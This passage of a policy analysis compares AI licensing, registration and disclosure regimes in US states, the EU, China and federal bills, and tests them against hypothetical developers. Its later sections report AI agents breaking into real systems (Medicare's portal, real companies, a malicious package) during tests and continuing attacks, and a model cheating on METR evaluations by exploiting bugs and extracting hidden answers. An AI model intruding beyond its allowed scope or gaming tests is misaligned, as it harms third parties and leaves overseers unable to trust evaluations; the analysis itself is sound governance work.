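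Neither Ashdown's pathogen result nor Birchall's missing test belongs in this basic statement. The report that a large developer publishes with each new model would have to cover both, if the tests were part of the developer's assessment of catastrophic risk. Birchall might therefore face a penalty for a misleading report while its registration remained valid. The office could make further reporting rules to cover more test results, but requiring developers to report danger would still not allow the office to refuse registration.

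Illinois adds a check on what developers report. Governor Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to *AI View* (2026), a summary by the law firm Simmons & Simmons. Large developers must file a disclosure statement with the state's emergency management agency from January 2027. From 2028 they must publish a framework and hire an independent auditor every year to assess whether they comply with the act's rules on frameworks. Illinois is the first US state to require such audits.

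In the formal model, a good audit would raise the share of lies that the authority detects. An auditor with access to Birchall's test records might find the early test and ask why the company had not reported it. Ashdown reported its result accurately, so the auditor would have less to object to there, unless the company had broken a promise in its own framework. Annual audits may come too late, because a developer can train and release several models in a year.

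These laws reflect what could pass as well as what legislators thought would work. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington research institute CSIS, finds that the strictest state bills failed, while milder ones that resemble the companies' existing practices became law. New York's bill originally required outside evaluations too, but the signed version did not. In 2024 California's governor vetoed an earlier bill whose most controversial parts included a requirement that developers be able to shut a model down completely. Opinion may be shifting, as the governor ordered research into a "kill switch" for AI agents after the Hugging Face attack, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

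### Fines and withdrawals in the European Union

The EU's AI Act treats false information and dangerous models separately. A developer does not need a licence to sell a general-purpose model in the EU, but it must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has met, or will meet, the threshold for "systemic risk". The act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. CSIS points out that the European definition of risk is also broader than the American one, and includes large-scale manipulation and violations of rights.

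Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and information. If the developer deliberately or negligently supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, the Commission can fine it under Article 101. An honest mistake made with proper care is not grounds for a fine. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million, a far greater deterrent than California's $1 million.

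The Commission can act against a dangerous model without proving that the developer lied. Article 92 lets it evaluate the model, or appoint independent experts to do so, and demand access to the model and its source code. If the evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk, Article 93 lets the Commission tell the developer to reduce that risk. The Commission can also tell the developer to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The act calls these instructions "requests", but a developer that ignores one risks the same fine as one that supplies false information.

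Europe's rules therefore work in nearly the opposite way to an integrity-only rule. Ashdown could release its model there without asking permission, then have to withdraw it because of a result it had reported honestly. Birchall would face a fine for an incomplete answer but could keep selling its safe model.

The Commission's powers to enforce these duties began on 2 August 2026, but developers of models already on sale before August 2025 have another year to comply. The Commission usually acts after release, so its power is weakest against models whose weights anyone can download. It is also still building the expertise to judge models. Its July 2026 plan, summarised by Simmons & Simmons, proposes a dedicated EU capacity to evaluate the cyber risks of advanced models, which would start work in 2027. This could help the Commission find dangers before or during a release, but the plan does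 not add a licensing requirement.

### Filing in China

Chinese law requires some developers to file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. The system grew out of rules on recommendation algorithms that took effect in 2022. As written, the procedure is close to one in which the regulator judges only whether the application is honest. The regulator should record a filing within 30 working days if the documents are complete. It must cancel a filing that a company obtained by hiding facts or submitting false documents, and in serious cases it can also fine the company up to 100,000 yuan.

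China's rules for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, add a security assessment. They apply to services for the public that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, a category broad enough to cover a general chatbot. They also require a model's output to uphold "core socialist values", so the regulator has to judge the substance of what a model writes.

In February 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee issued a technical document on what companies should test. Companies need a bank of at least 2,000 questions for checking what the model writes, and two separate banks of at least 500 questions each, one that the model should refuse to answer and one that it should answer. The model should refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions in the first of these two banks and no more than 5 per cent in the second. A legislature could set pass marks of this kind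 for pathogens, but these deal mostly with politics, discrimination and other kinds of content.

Officials also run their own tests. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that they were putting batches of questions to models from companies including ByteDance and Alibaba. An unnamed employee of one company said it failed the first time without a clear explanation, consulted other companies about what to change, and passed after several months. Procedures may have changed since. By this account, officials were deciding on the merits, even though the law calls the procedure a filing. China's securities regulator likewise went on judging the merits of share offerings after adopting a registration system.

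The review covers public services, not training. The 2023 rules do not apply to a company that develops a model only for research and does not offer it to the Chinese public. A service that merely uses a model already on the regulator's list can use a simpler local registration. The Chinese system is therefore closest to a deployment licence, and an honest developer can be refused one because its chatbot gives political answers the regulator finds unacceptable. It is less clear that the system would stop Ashdown, because the tests are not mainly designed to detect help with pathogens.

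### The US order and the controls on Fable and Mythos

US federal policy moved towards official review in 2026, although the government denied that it was creating licences. In April, Anthropic restricted the release of its model Mythos, which could reportedly find thousands of weaknesses in major operating systems without human help. According to CSIS, Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, then spoke of a process in which companies would release such models only "after they've been proven safe". This would have put the burden of proof on companies, much as drug law does.

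President Trump's executive order of 2 June was much weaker. It created a voluntary framework for companies to give the government access to their models before release. The order included a statement that nothing in the relevant section authorised "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. That remained the government's formal position.

On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and to Fable, another Anthropic model. Export controls require a company to get permission before supplying certain goods or technology to foreigners. CSIS describes the directive as blocking access for people who were not US citizens. The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, reports in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the directive removed the models from public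 access altogether. Both accounts could be true, because a company that cannot check every user's citizenship may have to shut everyone out.

Two weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners and said the government had asked for this limit. It had told officials about its plans and the model's abilities beforehand. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited release "bad news" and said the company had wanted to offer the model to everyone. On 8 July the news site Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. In early August the government reportedly completed the voluntary framework but did not publish it.

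The Center for American Progress argues that these steps together amount to licensing without explicit authority from Congress, because the government now decides what standards a model must meet, who may use it early and when the public may have it. The controls on Anthropic showed other companies what could happen if they refused a "voluntary" request. Since the criteria are secret, the think tank fears that a president could favour a company in which his family had invested, or give one political party early access to a model before an election. It accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and it wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with public disclosure and court review.

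The argument is strongest for Anthropic, which needed official permission to supply its models to foreigners. It is less clear for OpenAI, which followed a request and did not mention any threat of export controls in its public explanation. The SEC has similar informal influence over share offerings, but it publishes its rules and cannot refuse an honest offering on the merits. An AI developer has no such assurance if the government can impose export controls when the developer refuses a request.

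A company may also find it hard to challenge such controls. The main US export control statute exempts decisions made under it from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including the usual right to judicial review. If the June directive rested on that statute, as Commerce Department controls normally do, Anthropic could not rely on the Administrative Procedure Act's protections for licence holders. It could still bring a constitutional claim, for example that the government had restricted its speech without clear standards.

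Secret criteria also give developers a reason to tell the government as little as possible. If Ashdown described its pathogen result to officials, it could not know whether they would ask for a short delay, impose export controls or do nothing. Independent testing reduces this problem. According to CSIS, by mid-2026 the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release. Its staff might discover the pathogen result themselves, but there would still be no published rule on what should happen next.

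## Proposed licences for frontier AI and their grounds for refusal

Since 2024, legislators and campaign groups have drafted stronger controls on frontier AI than any US law now contains. None of the main proposals adopts an integrity-only rule. The closest is a 2025 Senate bill that would let a company release a model however badly it did in government tests, as long as the company took part and gave officials the information they asked for. Most of the others would let an authority stop an honest company because its model is dangerous.

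### Early proposals to approve models in advance

The Center for AI Policy, a Washington research and advocacy group, published one of the most demanding schemes, *Model Legislation*, in April 2024. It combined permits with hardware monitoring, wider civil liability, a dedicated government office and emergency powers. A company would have needed separate permits for its hardware, for training, for holding model weights and for deployment. Officials would have scored each application for safety and could have refused an honest one. Systems above a certain level of danger could not have received a permit.

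Critics of the bill worried about its emergency powers. Green-Lowe, the director of the Center for AI Policy, replied to one of them in a *letter to the editor of reason magazine*, pointing out that the powers would lapse after two months, not six, without the president's approval. Another objection was that the agency could tighten its rules freely but had to make formal findings before relaxing them. That would protect the public if the agency grew too close to the industry, but it would also make a mistaken rule harder to correct. The Center later published a second model bill, the Responsible AI Act of 2025.

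Under ControlAI's proposed training licences for Britain, the regulator would have to judge each model from a forecast, before the model existed.

The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, a bill introduced in the US Senate in December 2024, was narrower. It covered only chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks from models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A new office in the Commerce Department would have designed an evaluation, and developers would have run it and sent in the results. The office would have measured the danger against what a person could do without access to a frontier model. It could have banned the release of any model whose risks it found "insufficiently mitigated".

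Ashdown would probably have failed this review because of its pathogen result. Birchall would probably have passed, because its managers would have had to report only the results of the official evaluation, which did not include the faulty early test. But officials could have asked for more material, and the bill allowed fines of up to $1 million a day for violating any of its provisions.

The bill made it illegal to release a model that the office had prohibited, but it was not quite a licensing law. It did not expressly require developers to wait for the office's decision, which could take 90 days, and the office did not have to review every model. In the formal model, if the office reviewed a random half of the applications at the original detection rates, about 7.1 of the ten dangerous AI models would reach the public, compared with 4.2 if it reviewed them all.

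### A test that no model has to pass

Senator Josh Hawley introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in the U.S. Senate in September 2025. The bill does not require any model to pass a safety test, though press accounts have described it as requiring one before release.

Under the bill, the Department of Energy would set up a programme to test advanced AI systems, which Legisletter's *S. 2938* defines as those trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and, on request, give the energy secretary any information needed for the programme, which could include the model's code, training data and weights. Releasing an advanced system without doing both would be illegal, with a penalty of at least $1 million for each day of violation.

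The department would send the developer a report on the risks it found and use the results to advise Congress. If its testers confirmed that Ashdown's model helps people make pathogens, Ashdown could still release the model the next day. Within 360 days, the department would also have to recommend a permanent system of oversight, including any licensing requirements it thought necessary. Congress would have to pass another law to create those requirements.

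The bill resembles an integrity-only rule because a developer loses the right to release its model only by refusing to cooperate or withholding information. But it has no clause on false statements. If officials asked Birchall for all its test results and its managers left one out, the company could not legally release its model until it supplied the missing result. The same would apply if a clerk left the result out by mistake, because the bill does not require the company to know about the omission.

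An invented test result is harder to classify, because the company would have supplied something and a court would have to decide whether false data can count as "information necessary to carry out the program". Prosecutors could charge the managers under the general law against lying to federal officials, but a conviction would not by itself make the release illegal. A true integrity-only rule would need to specify whether false data counts.

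The bill is also vague about timing. It contains no application for officials to grant, sets no deadline for the tests and does not define what taking part means. A developer could argue that it complies once it has enrolled and answered every request. The department could reply that a developer has not taken part until the tests are finished. Under the department's reading, slow testing could keep a safe model off the market for months without any finding of danger, while the developer's reading could put a dangerous model on sale before anyone has tested it.

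The bill would work better in one respect than an integrity-only licence based on the developer's own tests. Officials who have the weights can look for danger themselves, so they depend less on what the company discloses, and the company gains less by not testing. But the bill provides for classified testing, so the people at risk from Ashdown's model might never learn the result.

### Registration and auditors in the FRONTIER Act

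The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, combines disclosure, private auditing and emergency powers. It would bar large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model unless they had filed a disclosure statement and paid a fee. A developer counts as large if it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI over the previous three years.

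As in New York's law, the statement covers basic facts such as the company's addresses, owners and contacts. The bill gives officials no stated power to reject it, so the requirement is a registration rather than a licence. False information would cost the company $10,000 a day, ten times New York's penalty. That comes to $3.65 million a year, which is serious for a company with revenue of $50 million but trivial for one with revenue in the billions.

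The standard for a false statement varies by document. Any false information in the registration can lead to the daily penalty. In the safety report that accompanies a new model, a developer must not "knowingly" make an inaccurate statement or convey a false impression, material or not. The largest developers must also report to the government on how they will respond to an audit. They are liable for any material misrepresentation or omission in that report, and the bill does not include a knowledge requirement. Auditors break the law only if they knowingly make a material misrepresentation or omission.

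Birchall's managers knew that their list was incomplete, so the company could face a penalty of up to $1 million for each day that its safety report remained misleading. It could not avoid the penalty by proving that the missing test was faulty. Ashdown's managers could overstate the strength of their safeguards without penalty if they sincerely believed what they wrote. California's law is stricter because it excuses a false statement only if it was both reasonable and sincere. The FRONTIER Act has a similar exception for reasonable statements made in good faith, but a statement that a company knows to be false could hardly qualify.

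The only true licence in the bill is for auditors. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire an auditor, called an "independent verification organization". Before licensing an auditor, an under secretary of commerce would have to find that it is independent of the AI industry and that its methods are adequate to keep catastrophic risk from the models it assesses at an acceptable level. The bill defines risk as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh it. The government would therefore conduct a merits review of each auditor, which would then conduct a merits review of the developer that hired it.

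The under secretary would have to revoke an auditor's licence if the auditor's plan turned out to be materially misleading or inaccurate, apparently even if the error was innocent. A court might read a requirement of dishonesty into this rule, as the English Court of Appeal did in AA (Nigeria).

An auditor would also lose its licence if models it had verified proved unacceptably risky, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This gives auditors a reason to report every danger they find. But the developer chooses its auditor and might replace a strict one with a more lenient one.

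An unfavourable audit would not stop a release. If Ashdown were large enough to need an auditor, the auditor could report that its safeguards were inadequate and recommend better ones. Ashdown would then have 14 days to describe what it had done or intended to do, and the auditor would have another seven days to judge whether that was enough. No clause expressly requires Ashdown to accept the recommendations. It would have to publish a version of the report, which might embarrass it, but an honest developer could lawfully go ahead until the government used its emergency power.

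### Emergency orders

Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". An auditor that found such a risk would have to tell the secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days, then a final order lasting 90 days, renewable on a new finding. Disobeying an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. A draft bill in the Senate would also let the government block models.

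The secretary would not need to show that the developer had lied. Unlike the FDA, the secretary would bear the burden of proof and would have to show at a hearing that "adequate evidence" supported the order. Until the secretary issued a final order, the developer could challenge a provisional one in court only by claiming that the law itself was unconstitutional.

Whether Ashdown's model would qualify depends on the bill's odd definition of an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of causing mass casualties or more than $1 billion of damage in certain ways, which include helping someone to make a biological weapon. Ashdown's model arguably presents that risk as soon as it is on sale, even if nobody is yet trying to make a weapon. Ashdown would reply that "imminent" must mean that a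 disaster is close. On the broader reading, the emergency power would be almost as wide as merits review, although the government could use it only after discovering the danger.

An emergency order could cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs. That would help if Ashdown tried to rename the model or release a slightly different one. The order would not retrieve weights that people had already downloaded.

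The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office describes emergency orders as the only way federal officials could restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. If that was the reason for the export controls on Fable and Mythos, the government would have had to issue an emergency order instead, with written reasons and a hearing. Officials could still try to avoid this procedure by giving a different reason, such as keeping the technology from a foreign government.

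### Bans and charters

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much stricter bill in September 2026, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which would ban the development and deployment of artificial superintelligence. The bill defines this as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The first part also covers systems that someone could easily modify to reach that level.

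The bill would also pause work on less capable systems. According to *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI* (Stan, 2026), the pause would apply to systems trained with at least 10^25 operations and last until a new federal department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Any company that built or sold such systems would then need a charter from the department.

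Under this bill, if a company honestly reported that its model matched human abilities across a broad range of tasks, the department would supervise the model's destruction. Anyone who tried to break or get around the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, and a company could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

These penalties would give developers a strong reason to understate what their models can do, or to avoid finding out. A lie in a charter application might count as an attempt to get around the ban, though the sponsors' summary doesn't mention false statements. The department would have to monitor frontier systems throughout their development, so it would not depend entirely on what developers wrote. Its monitoring would need to be very good at detecting lies, because developers would lie more often if telling the truth had worse consequences.

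In March 2026, Sanders had already proposed a U.S. Senate bill that would halt the construction of large AI data centres until Congress passed laws requiring the government to review and approve AI products before their release. The bill leaves most of the design of that review to later legislation.

Representative Jayapal's charter framework combines federal approval before release with the certifications that executives would sign under penalty of perjury. Perjury normally requires swearing to something one does not believe, so a sincere but overconfident executive at Ashdown could certify that its safeguards were adequate without committing perjury. An executive who had read the pathogen result and privately doubted the safeguards would risk prison by signing. The certifications would mainly deter lies about dangers that executives already recognised, and the approval process would have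 to identify any others.

New York legislators have proposed a licence that extends far beyond frontier AI. The *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Licensing Act* would cover systems that could significantly harm people's financial, privacy, emotional or other interests, including software that profiles people for advertising. New York's Department of State would have discretion to issue or refuse a licence under the rules for that type of licence, and could suspend one immediately in an emergency.

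Under this bill, if a system's source code is public, the platform hosting it counts as the system's operator. A host may know almost nothing about how the thousands of programs it hosts were tested. It could truthfully answer "unknown" to most questions about their dangers, so an honesty rule would reveal little about those dangers.

### The proposals compared

The table gives the position in December 2026. The entries for the Center for AI Policy, ControlAI, the superintelligence ban and Jayapal's framework are based on published summaries. A dash means the text or summary sets no specific rule. The general law against lying to federal officials would apply to all the federal schemes.

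| Proposal | What needs permission | Who decides | Grounds for refusal | False statements | Deadline | Appeal | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Policy model bill (2024) | Hardware, training, holding weights, deployment | New federal agency | Poor safety score, or extreme danger | — | — | Within the agency, then the courts | Model text only |
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act (2024) | Release above 10^26 operations requires notice, and the office may prohibit it | Commerce Department office | Insufficiently mitigated chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risk | — | 90 days | Second review, or review by the commerce secretary, within 90 days | Defunct |
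| ControlAI's British licences | Training above 10^25 operations | National regulator | Predicted danger | — | — | — | Proposal only |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Release above 10^26 operations | No approval decision; Energy Department runs tests | Not taking part, or not supplying requested information | — | — | — | Introduced, not enacted |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925): registration | Large developers' work on frontier models | No approval decision; under secretary receives filings | No current filing, or unpaid fee | $10,000 a day | — | — | Introduced, not enacted |
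| FRONTIER Act: auditors | Auditing the largest developers | Under secretary of commerce | Lack of independence, or inadequate methods | Licence revoked if the plan is materially misleading or inaccurate | — | — | As above |
| FRONTIER Act: emergency orders | Nothing in advance | Commerce secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | — | Provisional orders last up to 45 days; final orders last 90 days and are renewable | Hearing decided within 30 days of a request; court review of final orders | As above |
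| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (H.R. 10538) | Building or selling systems of at least 10^25 operations, after a pause | New federal department | Superintelligence, or breach of the department's future rules | — | — | — | Introduced, not enacted |
| Jayapal's charter framework (2026) | Release of high-risk systems | Federal government | Failure to win approval | Perjury | — | — | Framework only |

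The federal bills introduced since 2025 will expire if the current Congress doesn't pass them before it ends in January 2027. Their sponsors could then reintroduce them.

### Does drug-style approval suit AI?

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023), the most influential early case for licensing, presented licences as one way to make developers follow safety standards, and a regulator with the power to investigate and punish violations as another. It said that licensing might be too great a burden for the models of the time, but could become justified if later models posed a serious threat to public safety.

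In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, who co-wrote the model of product approval discussed earlier, and Carson Ezell consider whether the FDA's system would suit frontier AI. They define approval regulation as a system in which a company must run certain experiments and the government bases its permission at least partly on the results. They warn that a simple copy of drug regulation would fit AI badly, because the product is hard to define, the possible harms are deeply uncertain and can spread from one place to another, and many companies may help to build and use one system. They hope that better tests and experience with other kinds of regulation will reduce these problems.

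The definition of the product matters because a drug keeps the same chemical composition after approval, while a developer can change a model every week, so approving one version proves little about later ones. The FRONTIER Act requires a new safety report after a "substantial modification", and officials would have to write criteria for what counts as one. An integrity-only licence would need such criteria too, since a developer can't give a complete account of a model without knowing which version the account must cover.

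The 2024 Senate bill reduced the uncertainty about harm by naming five types of risk. This would have given officials a clearer question to answer, but they could not have banned a model merely because it might escape its developer's control. If officials judged only the honesty of the application, they would not have to predict harm, but the public would be unprotected against a pathogen.

### Would licensing work, and whom would it favour?

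Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two computer scientists at Princeton, argued in 2023 that licensing was neither feasible nor effective. The cost of training a model of any given ability keeps falling, so a government would have to watch more and more people to stop all unlicensed development. They also feared that licences would leave a few companies in control of the market. If most businesses depended on the same few models, a single flaw could cause failures in all those businesses.

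Falling training costs limit how long a licence can work, but it can still be useful. As long as only a few companies can afford to train the most capable models, refusing one of them a licence might give vaccine makers or software companies a year or two to prepare. The delay is less useful if the law is not updated as training gets cheaper. Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, officials could raise the threshold of 10^26 operations but not lower it, so a more efficient model could one day have the same dangerous abilities as Ashdown's and fall outside the law.

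An integrity-only rule doesn't solve this problem either. A developer that needs no licence has no application to lie in.

The fear of concentration is more relevant to the choice between judging honesty and judging risk. Most of the frontier bills use high thresholds, so an ordinary start-up would not need a licence. Among companies that did need one, merits review might still favour established ones, as state securities laws did when lobbyists won exemptions for shares listed on an exchange. An integrity-only rule would give a newcomer that could afford the paperwork the same right to a licence as Google, but it would do so by licensing dangerous companies, whether new or established.

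### Regulating the company instead of the model

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, proposes special rules for companies that spend very large sums on AI research and development, instead of for models whose training computation exceeds a threshold. Training computation has become a worse guide to a model's abilities, partly because developers can improve a model's answers by letting it do more computation after training. Some dangers also come from what a company does with a model internally, before any release.

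A duty of candour suits this approach better than it suits a single licence application. A company could be required to report whatever it learned about serious risks, whether the information concerned a finished model, an experiment or a security failure. For example, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, there might have been no deployment application for the company to correct.

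A threshold based on spending could miss a small company that cheaply turns someone else's published weights into something dangerous. The FRONTIER Act partly avoids this by combining the two approaches. Its registration and audit duties depend on revenue and spending, but its safety reports and emergency orders apply to any developer of a frontier model. Ashdown could be too small to register and still receive an emergency order.

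### What developers now want

In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency to license models above a certain level of ability and revoke licences when necessary. OpenAI's June 2026 proposal for a federal law put more emphasis on disclosure. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) explains that OpenAI wants Congress to adopt the main rules from California, New York and Illinois, prevent states from making their own, and strengthen the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

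CSIS sees signs of a consensus on requiring developers to publish and follow safety frameworks. It lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as well as the laws already passed.

OpenAI's preference is weak evidence about which system would be safest, because a large company can afford to comply with either a licence or a disclosure rule and gains from having one national standard. But its argument against 50 separate state systems is reasonable, since a developer can't easily release a different model in each state.

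The effect of overriding state law depends on what Congress puts in its place. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from adopting or enforcing new duties for developers on catastrophic-risk disclosure, auditing and incident reporting. The ban on auditing rules expressly includes any requirement related to catastrophic risk that developers obtain registration, certification "or other approval" as a condition of releasing a model. If the bill passed in this form, a state could not refuse Ashdown a licence because of its pathogen result, or refuse Birchall one for lying about its tests.

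## What developers know about their models when they apply

Developers can report only the dangers they have found. An application might omit a danger because the company doesn't know about it, the evidence is too uncertain for a clear answer, or managers have concealed it. A ban on knowingly false statements covers only concealment. In 2026, however, two of the largest developers missed serious incidents for months, and expert testers could not agree on a single figure for one model's capabilities. A regulator would have had some of the same difficulties.

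### The breach that OpenAI found eight weeks late

In June 2026 OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that it did not plan to release. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that one task was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria, an Australian state. The model was supposed to use published statistics, but early on 19 June an agent running on it broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent ran commands on the server and retrieved internal files. OpenAI has found no evidence that the agent saw anyone's medical records.

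Documents tabled in the Australian parliament show that OpenAI took up to 54 days to find its agent's Medicare breach and about 29 more to report it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, during a review of billions of test and training runs that the company began after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed an address that the Australian agency uses for tip-offs from the public, and the agency's staff first saw the message a day and a half later. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that Australia's prime minister said the investigation would also examine why government systems had failed to detect the breach.

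The two delays would count differently under a licensing law. Suppose OpenAI had applied for a licence in late July and had to list every outside system that its models had entered without permission. A list without the Medicare portal would have been false, but nobody at the company knew about the breach. After the security team recorded it, the same list would have been knowingly false if the managers who signed the application had read the team's findings. If the findings had never reached them, they could still claim ignorance under a strict knowledge standard, though probably not under the duty of candour in *RKO*.

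OpenAI's email shows that a careful statement can still be unreliable. In it, OpenAI told the agency that the company's review had "found no evidence" that the model accessed credentials, such as passwords or access keys. But according to IT-Online, OpenAI's later statement listed credentials among the things the model retrieved. OpenAI may have learned more in between, and the email could have been accurate about what the review had found by then. An authority that receives such a statement needs to know how thoroughly the company looked. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the breaches and admitted that it should have handled its response better.

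### What Anthropic believed in July

OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack prompted Anthropic to check 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models might have reached the internet. It began on 23 July and had found three incidents by the next day. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the models were doing "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which they had to break into a simulated computer and find a hidden piece of data. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the company that built the tests, knew.

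The models broke into the real systems of three organisations. In one exercise, the fictional target shared its name with a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company and reached a database containing several hundred rows of its data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site, and 15 real systems installed it. Anthropic dated the earliest incidents to April. The two organisations it had managed to contact by 30 July had not noticed the break-ins.

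If Anthropic had applied for a licence in June and certified that no Claude model had ever broken into a real system during a test, the certificate would have been false, but not knowingly so, because the people signing it would have believed the tests were sealed off from the internet. The company's own transcripts contained the proof, but nobody had searched them for it.

It is harder to decide whether such a certificate would break a stricter rule, such as the FCC's requirement that written statements have a reasonable basis. Anthropic admitted that it and Irregular could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly, and a regulator could argue that a company that hadn't checked had no basis for writing "never". Anthropic could have avoided the problem by writing that it knew of no such incident, which was true in June. But accepting that wording would give companies a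 reason not to look for incidents, just as a ban on knowing falsehoods gives them a reason not to test.

A thorough search can also miss things. In July Anthropic reported three incidents, the earliest in April. In September it disclosed a fourth, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The July search, which relied on an AI agent, had missed some transcripts that staff later found while collecting records for METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other cases as serious. The July account was therefore wrong despite a large effort to get it right. If a law had punished that error as harshly as a lie, Anthropic would have had a reason not to search again.

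Anthropic also changed its view of the incidents. In July it thought they were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend. The models had written in their reasoning that the targets were simulated, and Anthropic largely accepted this. Later it reran parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with clearer signs that the internet was real, and the model usually kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic had also been encouraged in July that its newest model stopped once it realised its target was real, but in most reruns of that episode the model continued the attack.

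Anthropic had the full record of these incidents in July and still misjudged the risk. Its July opinion would probably pass the VEPCO case's test for honest opinions, since the company appears to have been sincere and labelled the account as its current understanding. But an authority relying on that opinion would have underestimated the danger. An application filed before the models' release would have included even less warning, because Anthropic's pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe.

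### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

A developer can also know exactly what happened in a test without knowing what the result means. One common measure of a model's ability is its time horizon. Testers give the model software tasks, record how long each would take a skilled person, and estimate the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with a time horizon of ten hours has an even chance of completing a task that would take a skilled person ten hours.

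When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. The model exploited bugs in the tests or used methods the task forbade. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR got three very different estimates depending on how it scored these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
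|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | More than 270 hours | Estimate exceeds the test's reliable range |

The way testers score cheating can change a model's measured time horizon. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on five and fails two. Its success rate is 30 per cent if cheating counts as failure, as it does under METR's standard method, 80 per cent if cheating counts as success, and 60 per cent if testers ignore those five tasks. Tasks of that length are therefore beyond the model's time horizon under METR's method but within it under the other two.

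METR's collection also has few long tasks, with only five of the 228 taking a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval around the 71-hour estimate is so wide. METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement.

An applicant could report any one of these figures truthfully and still mislead the authority. If a licensing law refused models with a time horizon above 40 hours, a developer would naturally report 11.3 hours, though it might tell investors about the 270. It could point out that the tester's standard method produced the lower figure. But the authority could not tell from that figure alone how often the model had cheated, and a tendency to break rules may worry a safety regulator more than the model's skill at software.

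If the developer reports all three figures and explains the scoring, the authority learns how uncertain the evidence is. If managers know about all three and report only the lowest to make the model look safe, they conceal that uncertainty. A rule against false statements might not cover this, because 11.3 hours is a genuine result. A rule that also covers misleading omissions, like the FCC's, would be more likely to cover it.

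Despite the uncertainty, METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, relying on the general trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI supplied. This shows that reviewers can judge risk without a precise measurement, but they may depend on the developer's honesty to do so. OpenAI had a legal right to block conclusions that drew on its confidential information. METR reports that the company's review did not change the findings, but it warned the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

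### How fast Anthropic is improving its models

More access helps reviewers but doesn't always settle the question. From 12 August to 29 October, METR studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR thought Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

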